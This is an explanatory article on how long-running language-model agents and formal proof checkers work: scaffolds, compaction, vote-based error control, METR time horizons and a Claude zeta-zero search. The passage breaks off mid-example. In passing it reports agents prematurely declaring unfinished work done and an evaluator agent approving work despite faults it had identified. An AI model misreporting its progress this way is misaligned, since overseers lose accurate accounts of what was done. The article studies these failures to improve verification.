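# Long-running reasoning by language models and how their results are checked

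## Chat sessions, agents and formal proofs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by producing what is likely to come next. This ability lets it answer questions, write working software and construct mathematical arguments. Most people use these models in short exchanges of questions and replies. During 2025 and 2026, laboratories also learned to run a model on one problem for hours or days. Software around the model stores its progress, gives it tools such as a command line, and divides the work among many copies.

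Runs of this kind now produce more mathematics than people can read. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts its length at 13 million lines, which the system wrote in 11 days. A month later OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released 722 mathematics papers in one batch, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). A wrong proof in fluent prose can look like a right one, so anyone who wants to use these results has to know which of them a person or program has verified. Whether a result has been verified depends on how the run worked and what kind of check followed it.

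### A single chat session

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. In a chat session the user types a prompt, software converts it into tokens, and the model produces new tokens one after another, usually a stretch of reasoning and then the answer. All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. The window covers input and output together, so a long prompt leaves less room for the reasoning, as Bolin (2026) points out in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent. When the user asks a follow-up question, the software sends the earlier conversation again with the new message at the end, so the earlier text still takes up room in the window.

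The formula n² + n + 41 gives 41, 43, 47 and 53 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, all of them prime (divisible only by 1 and themselves). A model might be asked how many n from 0 to 99 give a prime. In a chat session without tools, it has to do the arithmetic in writing. There are a hundred values, the largest of them 9,941, and showing that a number of that size is prime requires trying all 25 primes below 100 as divisors. The whole task takes well over a thousand small divisions. One slip can change the count, and nothing in the session would show it. The model might also skip the work and give a number from its training data, and the reply could read exactly the same.

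Longer tasks can run out of room in the context window, and quality drops before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, an engineering post from September 2025, describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens in its window grows. The post attributes this partly to the model relating every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens, so ten times the text means a hundred times as many pairs. The decline is gradual and is milder in some models than in others.

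A chat session also keeps the model's reasoning only in the context window, so a new session starts with no record of what the model has tried. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

The most serious problem with a chat session, at least for mathematics, is that it has no outside test. If the model writes halfway through that a lemma (an auxiliary result) holds, everything after it builds on that claim, and only more text from the same model could contradict it. Even a small error rate per step adds up over thousands of steps.

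### The agent loop

An agent is a model run in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and repeats this until it ends the run or someone stops it. The software that runs the loop is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness.

Bolin describes one cycle in detail. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. This prompt is the model's only information about the state of the work, apart from what it learned in training. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command itself, so the scaffold runs it, appends the command and its output to the prompt, and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. One instruction from a user can set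 off hundreds of these cycles.

An agent given the counting task will probably reply first with a short program that tests each value for divisors. The scaffold runs the program, which finds 86 primes and 14 exceptions. The first exception is n = 40, where the value is 1,681, or 41 × 41. The agent can then check the count with a second program that uses another method, write both results to a file and stop. A processor does the divisions instead of the model working them out in text, which avoids arithmetic errors. The program can still be wrong. If it starts at n = 1, it counts 85 primes, and a second program by the same model may well start at 1 too.

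The prompt grows with every cycle, and the scaffold sends all of it each time. If each cycle adds a page, the scaffold sends 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pages over a hundred cycles, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of cycles. Bolin explains that OpenAI limits the computation by starting each new prompt with an exact copy of the old one. The servers can then reuse their earlier work, and the computation needed to run the model grows only in proportion to the prompt's length.

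That saves money but frees no room in the context window. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) describes leaving OpenAI's Codex agent alone for about 25 hours to build a design program from an empty folder. The agent wrote about 30,000 lines of code and used about 13 million tokens, which shows how much room a long run might need. Choi's loop has more steps than Bolin's outline. The agent plans, edits the code, runs tests, observes the results, repairs whatever failed, updates a status file and repeats the cycle. Once the start of the run is no longer in its context window, the agent depends on the status file.

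### What the scaffold adds

Choi put four text files in the project folder. One set the specification and defined "done". Another divided the work into milestones, each with its own test commands, and included an instruction for the agent to repair any failure before moving on. The third contained working instructions, and the fourth was a running log of the current status and the reasons for each decision.

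Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, relied on a similar log when Claude spent a few days writing a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The post recommends recording failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them. A sample entry lists a method that could not handle a set of equations and the method that replaced it.

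Too many notes can hinder an agent. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that first wrote a single large instruction file for its agents. The file took up space in the context window that the task needed, and it went out of date. The team replaced it with about 100 lines that point to other documents. Lopopolo writes that anything the agent cannot reach while it runs "effectively doesn't exist" for it, including agreements the engineers had made in a chat channel.

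Compaction keeps a long run within the context window. When the working record nears a set limit, the scaffold obtains a summary of it, and the agent continues from the summary instead. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs and drops old tool output, and the agent also retains the five files it opened most recently. Details are dropped before anyone knows which ones will matter. If an agent shows that a lemma holds for odd n, but the summary says only that the lemma holds, every later step that uses the lemma inherits the mistake, and the passage that would have exposed it is no longer in the window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes keeping a complete log of the run outside the window, from which the agent can fetch any earlier stretch. This is only a partial remedy, because the agent still needs a reason to check the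 log.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, a habit sometimes called "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not fix this, so engineers at Anthropic cleared the window and started a new agent from a handover file. When they moved to Claude Opus 4.5, the habit was gone, and Anthropic later wrote that the resets "had become dead weight". Much of any scaffold compensates for the weaknesses of a particular model, so descriptions of scaffolds quickly become outdated.

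Subagents get around the limit by dividing the work. The main agent gives part of the task to a subagent, which has its own context window. According to Anthropic, a subagent may go through tens of thousands of tokens but typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. To count the primes of the form n² + n + 41 for n up to a very large number, a main agent could give each subagent a range and add up the totals. This keeps the details out of the main agent's context window, but it also means the main agent can't tell a subagent's mistaken report of success from a correct one.

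A shared task list helps keep agents from stopping too soon. In Anthropic's trials with Opus 4.5, later sessions sometimes declared a partly built web application finished because much of it already existed. Anthropic therefore had the first agent list more than 200 required features and mark them all as failing, so that later sessions could see what was missing. Mishra-Sharma encountered the same problem and recommends a simpler method, a loop that sends the agent back to work until it reports that it has met the target, up to 20 times in the example.

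However, the affirmation comes from the agent itself, and agents are poor judges of their own output. An engineer at Anthropic found that they praise it confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The engineer therefore divided the work among a planner that turned a short request into a specification, a generator that built the program, and an evaluator that operated the running program as a user would and failed any stage that fell below a fixed standard. The engineer gave a lone agent and the full arrangement the same one-sentence request for software for making simple video games. The lone agent's software looked right at first, but the game in it did not respond to the controls. The full arrangement planned 16 features over ten stages and produced a game that the engineer could play until a wall too high to jump blocked the way. It cost more than 20 times as much as the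 lone agent. This was one pair of runs, judged by the person who designed the arrangement, so it is better evidence of the kind of fault a reviewer can catch than of how often a reviewer will catch it.

The evaluator also needed a lot of correction. In early runs it identified real faults, concluded that they were minor and approved the work anyway. The engineer rewrote its instructions over several rounds, and some bugs still got through. Lopopolo's team nonetheless leaves almost all review to agents. One agent revises its code until the reviewing agents approve it, and human review is optional. The team argues that mistakes are easy to correct there, while waiting for review slows work considerably. That seems reasonable for an internal software product, but it works badly for a proof, where one wrong step in the middle can invalidate the whole argument.

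Mishra-Sharma's agent had what programmers call a test oracle, an outside standard of correctness firmer than a reviewer's judgment. Cosmologists already had a trusted program for the same calculation, and the agent compared its numbers with that program's, aiming for agreement within 0.1%. For a while, though, it ran the comparison at only one setting of the parameters, so it could not detect errors at other settings. A new theorem has no older program to compare with, but mathematics has a stricter outside test if someone writes the proof in a form a computer can check.

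### Statement, proof and kernel

Mathematicians usually write informal proofs, which use everyday mathematical language and omit steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step. Hales defines it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. This checking takes so many steps that in practice a computer has to do it, using software called a proof assistant. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its main library, Mathlib, contained nearly 300,000 theorems by October 2026, and new proofs can cite any of them without proving them again. Writing a statement or proof in a proof assistant's language is called formalization.

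Here is a complete theorem in Lean, from the course notes *Introduction*:

```
theorem easy : 2 + 2 = 4 :=
  rfl
```

The word `theorem` starts the declaration, and `easy` is the name later proofs can use to cite the result. The statement, 2 + 2 = 4, is between the colon and `:=`. Everything after `:=` is the proof, in this case the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that a thing equals itself. Lean computes both sides and gets 4 each time, so the rule applies. The same word proves that 40² + 40 + 41 = 41 × 41, the first case where the prime formula fails.

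*Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's official textbook, explains the idea behind this layout. Every expression in Lean has a type, such as "natural number" for 4 or "string" for a piece of text. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A false statement is a valid type that has no objects. Checking a proof therefore means checking its type, much as a programming language rejects a piece of text where a number belongs.

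Lean will accept a statement without any proof, and the statement may be wrong. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. Lean accepts this statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would come to light because no proof of the statement could pass. A formal statement that is weaker than the theorem, or about something slightly different, is more dangerous because it may have a short, valid proof. A reader has to judge whether a statement is faithful, meaning that it matches the informal theorem.

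The kernel is the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects a proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a reference text, describes it as a program with the minimum machinery for constructing expressions in Lean's logic and checking them. Hardly anyone writes proofs at that level. People and AI systems write tactics, commands such as `grind` that find small steps and assemble them into a proof, which the kernel then checks. If a bug in a tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it. According to Lean's textbook, most proof assistants can also pass the finished proof to other systems. An independent checker, a program other than Lean's own kernel, can then check it again.

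Every proof has to start from something, and the assumptions it starts from are its axioms. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an object from any collection that is not empty.
- `Quot.sound` turns equivalent things into equal ones, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become one and the same fraction.

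Lean's reference manual lists seven standard axioms, but mathematicians usually mean these three when they use the term. They are also the only axioms in the sample settings of Lean's Comparator, a tool that checks that the proved theorem is exactly the one in a separate reference file. The command `#print axioms` shows which axioms a theorem depends on. This matters because anyone can declare a new axiom, including the theorem they were supposed to prove, and the kernel will accept it without proof.

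`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and a finished proof contains none. The course notes follow `easy` with a theorem called `hard`, which states Fermat's Last Theorem (correctly excluding zero) and has `sorry` as its entire proof. Lean accepts this with a warning, which suits people who want to sketch an argument and fill the gaps later. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* explain that Lean stores `sorry` as a term in the proof like any other, so `#print axioms` reveals it, even in a lemma several levels below the theorem.

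Checking a formal proof is far easier than finding one. To check it, the kernel only has to confirm that a fixed rule permits each of a finite series of steps. To find it, one has to choose at each step among hundreds of thousands of known theorems and any number of lemmas that nobody has thought of yet, mostly without knowing whether the choice will lead to a proof. Factoring a number shows the same asymmetry. For n = 44, the prime formula gives 2,021. Trial division tests thirteen primes that don't divide this number before it reaches 43, but anyone who already has the factors can check them with one multiplication, 43 × 47, no matter who supplied them. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, notes from a course at MIT, see this as the reason Lean suits AI: a small trusted kernel checks proofs from a source that nobody has to trust. Because the kernel rejects invalid proofs, a model's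 mistakes during the search waste only time and money.

Formal proofs tend to be much longer than informal ones. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, calls the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor. Until recently, the main obstacle was writing the formal proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour by Hales's count. In 2026 AI systems took over much of the writing, and some of the difficulty moved to checking. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, and he could compile them only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

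### Asserted, reviewed, accepted

A result from a long run can have one of three standings. It is merely asserted if a model has stated it and nobody has checked it. This includes a subagent's summary or a line in a notes file, however many later steps rely on it. It also includes the chat answer to the counting question, even if that answer happens to be 86.

A reviewed result is one that a person or another model has read and approved. The reviewer could be an expert who spent months on a proof or an agent that approved it in a minute, so the label means little unless we know who read what. Model reviewers can miss the same errors as the model that did the work, like the two programs that both start at 1. There are also too few people to review everything. Lopopolo's team found that human checking became the bottleneck even for a single software product once agents wrote the code.

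Once a proof checker has accepted a result, nobody has to read the steps carefully to make sure they are correct. Lean's website promises "absolute correctness", which slightly overstates the case, since Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's reference manual separates honest attempts, where the only danger is a mistake, from proofs that someone may have built to mislead, for which it recommends extra precautions. No checker can determine whether the formal statement matches the intended claim.

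Parts of the same paper may be checked in different ways. A lemma may have a formal proof, while only a referee has checked the main theorem and nobody has checked a closing remark. Some mathematicians now sort their own work this way. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes having AI write the Lean code for research papers, sometimes with a person guiding the definitions and statements. Long papers on differential equations fall into five or six largely separate parts, and once one part has a formal proof, the author can take bigger risks with the rest. Taylor took a Lean course in 2025, missed several lectures and was, by Taylor's own account, probably the worst student in the class, but about ten hours of teaching were enough for Taylor to check with confidence that the papers' formalizations were correct.

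## How errors build up over long tasks: a puzzle of a million steps

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps. The chance that it gets n steps right in a row is pⁿ. At p = 0.99, it completes a 100-step task without an error about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle can extend this calculation to almost any number of steps. A stack of disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player has to move all the other disks out of the way before moving the largest, then move them all back on top of it, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. D disks take 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and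 1,048,575 for twenty. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve the twenty-disk puzzle about once in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷ attempts. To solve it half the time, the model would have to average no more than one error in about 1.5 million moves.

Leading models in 2025 fell far short of that. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which the best models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost never with many more. The paper's own system, MAKER, solved it with twenty disks and made no wrong moves. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers.

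### One move per call

MAKER calls the model separately for every move. Each prompt contains a strategy that works for any even number of disks, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the software passes to the next call. No prompt includes the rest of the history, so the context window stays almost empty however long the run lasts.

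Errors can still add up when the task is split this way, because each of the million calls can go wrong. But splitting makes each question small enough that it is practical for the software to ask it several times. Each answer counts as a vote, and the software keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. The run used k = 3, so for most moves three matching answers were enough.

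Before counting votes, the software also discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format. In early trials, the team had noticed that a confused model tended to reason at length without making progress, and that badly formatted answers often came with bad reasoning. In the full run, answers shorter than about 700 tokens were wrong about once in 1,000 times, and longer ones about once in ten. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. The filter mattered more for the few moves on which several answers were wrong together. When the software discarded badly formatted answers instead of repairing them, the first two votes were both wrong on fewer moves.

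### Why a lead of a few votes is enough

Meyerson and colleagues base their calculation on the worst case, in which each vote goes to the right answer with probability p and to the same wrong answer with probability 1 − p.

Take k = 3. One way for the right answer to win is the sequence right, right, wrong, right, right, which has probability p⁴(1 − p). Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)⁴p. The first is p³/(1 − p)³ times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every possible sequence and its mirror image, because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. For a general k, the odds of a right result against a wrong one are therefore pᵏ to (1 − p)ᵏ. One side wins sooner or later, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and the vote picks the right answer with probability

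pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

At p = 0.99, a single answer has odds of 99 to 1 of being right, and a vote has odds of 99ᵏ to 1. The whole run succeeds only if all 1,048,575 votes do:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a vote picks a wrong move | Wrong moves to expect in the run | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | about 1 in 10⁴⁶ |
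| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 votes to 4 increases the average number of answers per move from about 3.1 to 4.1. With a third more work, a run that would probably have failed almost certainly succeeds. Raising k to 5 would do the same for a puzzle 99 times as long, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With gpt-4.1-mini's error rate of about 1 in 1,000, a lead of three in theory gives a better than 99% chance of success. The team chose three because it was the smallest lead that would bring that chance to 95%.

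This method depends on splitting the task into small pieces. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, only one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the software would have to collect tens of thousands of answers to get three correct ones. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

### Errors that stay in the context window

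A few months before MAKER, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had used the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to work out how many steps a model can manage for a given p. Its chance of a flawless run falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Models with the last two accuracies would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

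To see whether real models behave like this, they designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, the chance that the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B (an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba), had made no errors fell below 50%. At a steady accuracy of 99% this would have taken 69 turns, so the model's accuracy must have fallen along the way.

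The drop in accuracy had two likely causes. The growing text might have distracted the model, or the model might have imitated its own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by replacing the model's earlier answers with their own, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and it occurs because a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

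Larger models stayed accurate for longer. Some with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Reasoning before each answer solved this problem. Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong record as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct results) weakens the tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. They also observed that these models worked out each turn afresh, without referring to their earlier answers.

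Removing the history also helped models that don't reason first, whereas telling them to check their own answers only partly fixed the problem. MAKER's calls contain no earlier errors for the model to imitate, except any that have carried over into the current position. A subagent or a session that starts from a handover file has some of the same protection, as long as the file is correct.

The team also asked how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered immediately managed no more than six. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. Majority voting added little, which fits the calculation above, because the votes were on the final total and any number of steps could already have gone wrong by then.

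### Where the simple model breaks down

Self-conditioning is one way steps can depend on each other. MAKER avoids it but needs another kind of independence, between the answers to the same question. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every position. If the model got one particular move right only 40% of the time and otherwise always chose the same wrong move, requiring a lead of three votes would select the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten would select it less than 2% of the time. More votes would make the wrong answer more likely to win, and one such position among the million would ruin the run.

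In two trial runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move came out wrong both times, which is encouraging. But those moves were only 1% of the puzzle, and in the full run one move took 18 rounds to settle. Many copies of a model also seem much more likely to share a misconception about mathematics than about moving disks, and if most of them accept a false lemma, a vote will confirm it.

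The formula pⁿ also treats every error as final, which is too pessimistic for most long runs. Suppose that tests catch nine out of ten errors, and these are fixed before anything else depends on them. An error rate of 1% per step then becomes 0.1%, and the chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. Making such repairs is a large part of an agent loop's purpose. Sinha and colleagues note that their measure doesn't account for them.

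Besides lowering the error rate, a reliable checker makes rare right answers usable, because the right answer has to turn up only once, while voting needs it to be common. If a model finds a valid proof of a lemma in one attempt out of a hundred, a vote among its attempts is useless. If a proof assistant checks each attempt, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one valid proof. This calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model lacks the idea that the proof needs, all 300 may fail for the same reason.

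The most serious difference between the puzzle and research is that the puzzle came with a list of steps. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy, and their method requires someone to divide the task into steps in advance. They write that finding such a division automatically is an open question. They also grant that a short program can solve the puzzle, which they chose to test whether errors can be kept out of a long process. Their software counted two answers as equal only if the moves matched exactly. Two correct proofs of the same lemma may not share a single line, so something would have to judge whether they prove the same thing. They suggest using a language model for such comparisons, but that model could also make mistakes. A research plan can also fail even if every step is correct, because a series of true lemmas may not lead to the theorem. Sinha and colleagues distinguish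 planning from execution, and both of these experiments measure only execution.

### METR's time horizon

The number of steps is rarely clear in tasks that include planning, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length in human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

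METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates the time horizon. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. An agent attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

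By this measure the Hanoi puzzle is short, because a programmer could spend a few minutes writing code that solves it. METR also wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

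METR's data on GPT-5 also test the simple model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so if every minute of work carried the same independent risk, it would succeed in roughly half its attempts at each task of about that length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the difference between success and failure evidently comes from the task, and repeating an attempt does not help on tasks that an agent always fails.

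In early 2026 the tasks started to become too easy for the models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the second figure. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because there were few very long tasks, the times people would need for many of them were guesses, and the model could already do nearly everything in the set. In May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

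On 20 November, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The same article puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with about seven months in the original study.

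The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful human attempts or none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

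The same proportional increase in human time can also require different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Under pⁿ, a task with ten times as many steps should be far harder, so human minutes are a poor substitute for n, at least for tasks of two to thirty minutes.

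The largest doubts concern the kind of task METR uses, which is self-contained, precisely specified and can be scored by a program. The people who set the human times were new to each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors; an employee who knows the project would often be faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at an 80% success rate with figures OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. The horizons that METR's chart would imply for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR side from the models' scores on a different index, and employees' familiarity with their own projects must account for some of the gap. The ratios are rough, but only a very large error would eliminate the gap.

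METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one of them, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports from an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The article contrasts this with coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning has something definite to reward. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its general index of capabilities. None of them met the standard it sets for employees, writes Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

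## Claude's search that improved a bound on the zeta function's zeros

Mathematical research requires choosing what to try as well as getting each step right. In August 2026 Anthropic published a case in which Claude did both. An unreleased research version of the model had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It failed, but it improved the answer to a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of certain points, the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, lie where the hypothesis puts all of them. Claude raised that figure to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). This brought the hypothesis no closer to a proof, which Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic found later, in November 2026.

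### Zeros and the critical line

The zeta function starts as a sum, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, which for s = 2 comes to about 1.645. The input s can also be a complex number, which can be drawn as a point on a plane with its real part measured across and its imaginary part upwards. For many inputs the sum doesn't settle on a value, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every point on the plane except s = 1.

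A zero is an input at which the function equals 0. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. All the others lie in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and they determine how the primes deviate from their average density. The first one above the horizontal axis is at a height of about 14.13, and infinitely many lie above it. Riemann thought it very likely that all the zeros in the strip have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them on one vertical line, called the critical line. Any of these zeros off the line would have a mirror image at the same height, so a zero with real part 0.6 would come with another with real part 0.4.

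Because the zeta function has infinitely many zeros, mathematicians count the zeros up to some height and ask what fraction must lie on the line as the height grows. Selberg showed in 1942 that this fraction stays above some positive number, and Levinson raised the bound to one third in 1974. Work on Levinson's method added about eight percentage points over the next 46 years. Conrey reached two fifths in 1989, and Pratt, Robles and colleagues reached 41.6% in 2020 in *More than five-twelfths of the zeros of ζ*. That bound stood until Claude's result.

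Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* explains that even a share of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because a tiny minority of zeros could still lie elsewhere. Similarly, there are infinitely many square numbers, but they make up only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers, and their share keeps shrinking towards zero as the range grows.

Claude's argument built on a 1973 paper by Hugh Montgomery rather than on Levinson's method. Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and deduced that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple. A zero is simple if it counts only once, as x = 1 does for x − 1 but not for (x − 1)². Later work showed that the part of Montgomery's calculation that deals with primes doesn't need the Riemann hypothesis. Then Goldston and Suriajaya (2026), in *Zeta zeros in a narrow vertical box*, proved that if all the zeros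 lie in a box around the line that narrows fast enough with height, two thirds of them are simple and on the line. By the summer of 2026, experts had reduced the problem to removing that one condition.

### Two sessions and sixty subagents

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, ran the search in Claude Code. In the first session, in late July, Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis directly. It generated 650 ideas and sent them to reviewers that looked for faults. According to Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, 106 of the ideas survived as consistent fragments, but none formed even part of a proof.

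The second session began in early August, with the first session's files still on the computer. Sumner told Claude to resume and to "take a big leap of faith in your capabilities". Claude replied that each of the 106 survivors was a restatement of a known theorem, a statement equivalent to the hypothesis, a numerical check that proved nothing general, or close to a tautology. "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder," it wrote. After more encouragement, it agreed to a full search on the understanding that it would report honestly whatever survived review.

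Over the next day and a half, the main agent coordinated about 60 subagents. Two of them developed the key mathematical ideas, and 13 supplied those two with ideas. Another 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed, 13 checked arguments, and two helped write the paper. Together they ran 2,400 shell commands. The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens.

Each subagent in the search had its own approach. It was told to write out its reasoning, identify the first step it could not fully justify, and test its method on functions that resemble the zeta function but have zeros off the critical line. The Riemann hypothesis is false for those functions, so any argument that seemed to prove it for one of them had to contain a mistake. Most approaches stopped at obstacles that experts already knew about.

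The successful approach began with a different goal. The main agent asked a subagent labelled E2 to limit the number of zeros off the critical line by counting the negative squares in a certain algebraic expression, a method explained below. According to Anthropic's published transcript, no human wrote these instructions. E2 worked for three and a half hours on the night of 3 August and found that counting the negative squares gave no useful limit. It then counted the positive squares and concluded that at least half of the zeros lie on the critical line.

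The main agent wrote, "My prior is that it's wrong," and pointed out that mathematicians had needed about 80 years to reach 5/12. It sent the argument to three reviewers who could not see each other's work, and asked each to look for a different fault: zeros outside the chosen range of heights affecting the count, a hidden use of the Riemann hypothesis in the calculation with primes, or a mistake in the linear algebra. They found none of these faults. A fourth reviewer repaired the technical approximations and simplified the argument. Sumner then asked whether the bound could be raised further, and the next morning a new subagent, starting from E2's output, found the inequality that gives two thirds.

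### Counting zeros with a matrix

Both steps rest on a way to count something without seeing it. A symmetric matrix is a square table of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns change places. It represents a quadratic form, an expression such as 2x² + 2xy + 2y². If z is a third variable that happens not to appear, the matrix of this form is

```
    2  1  0
A = 1  2  0
    0  0  0
```

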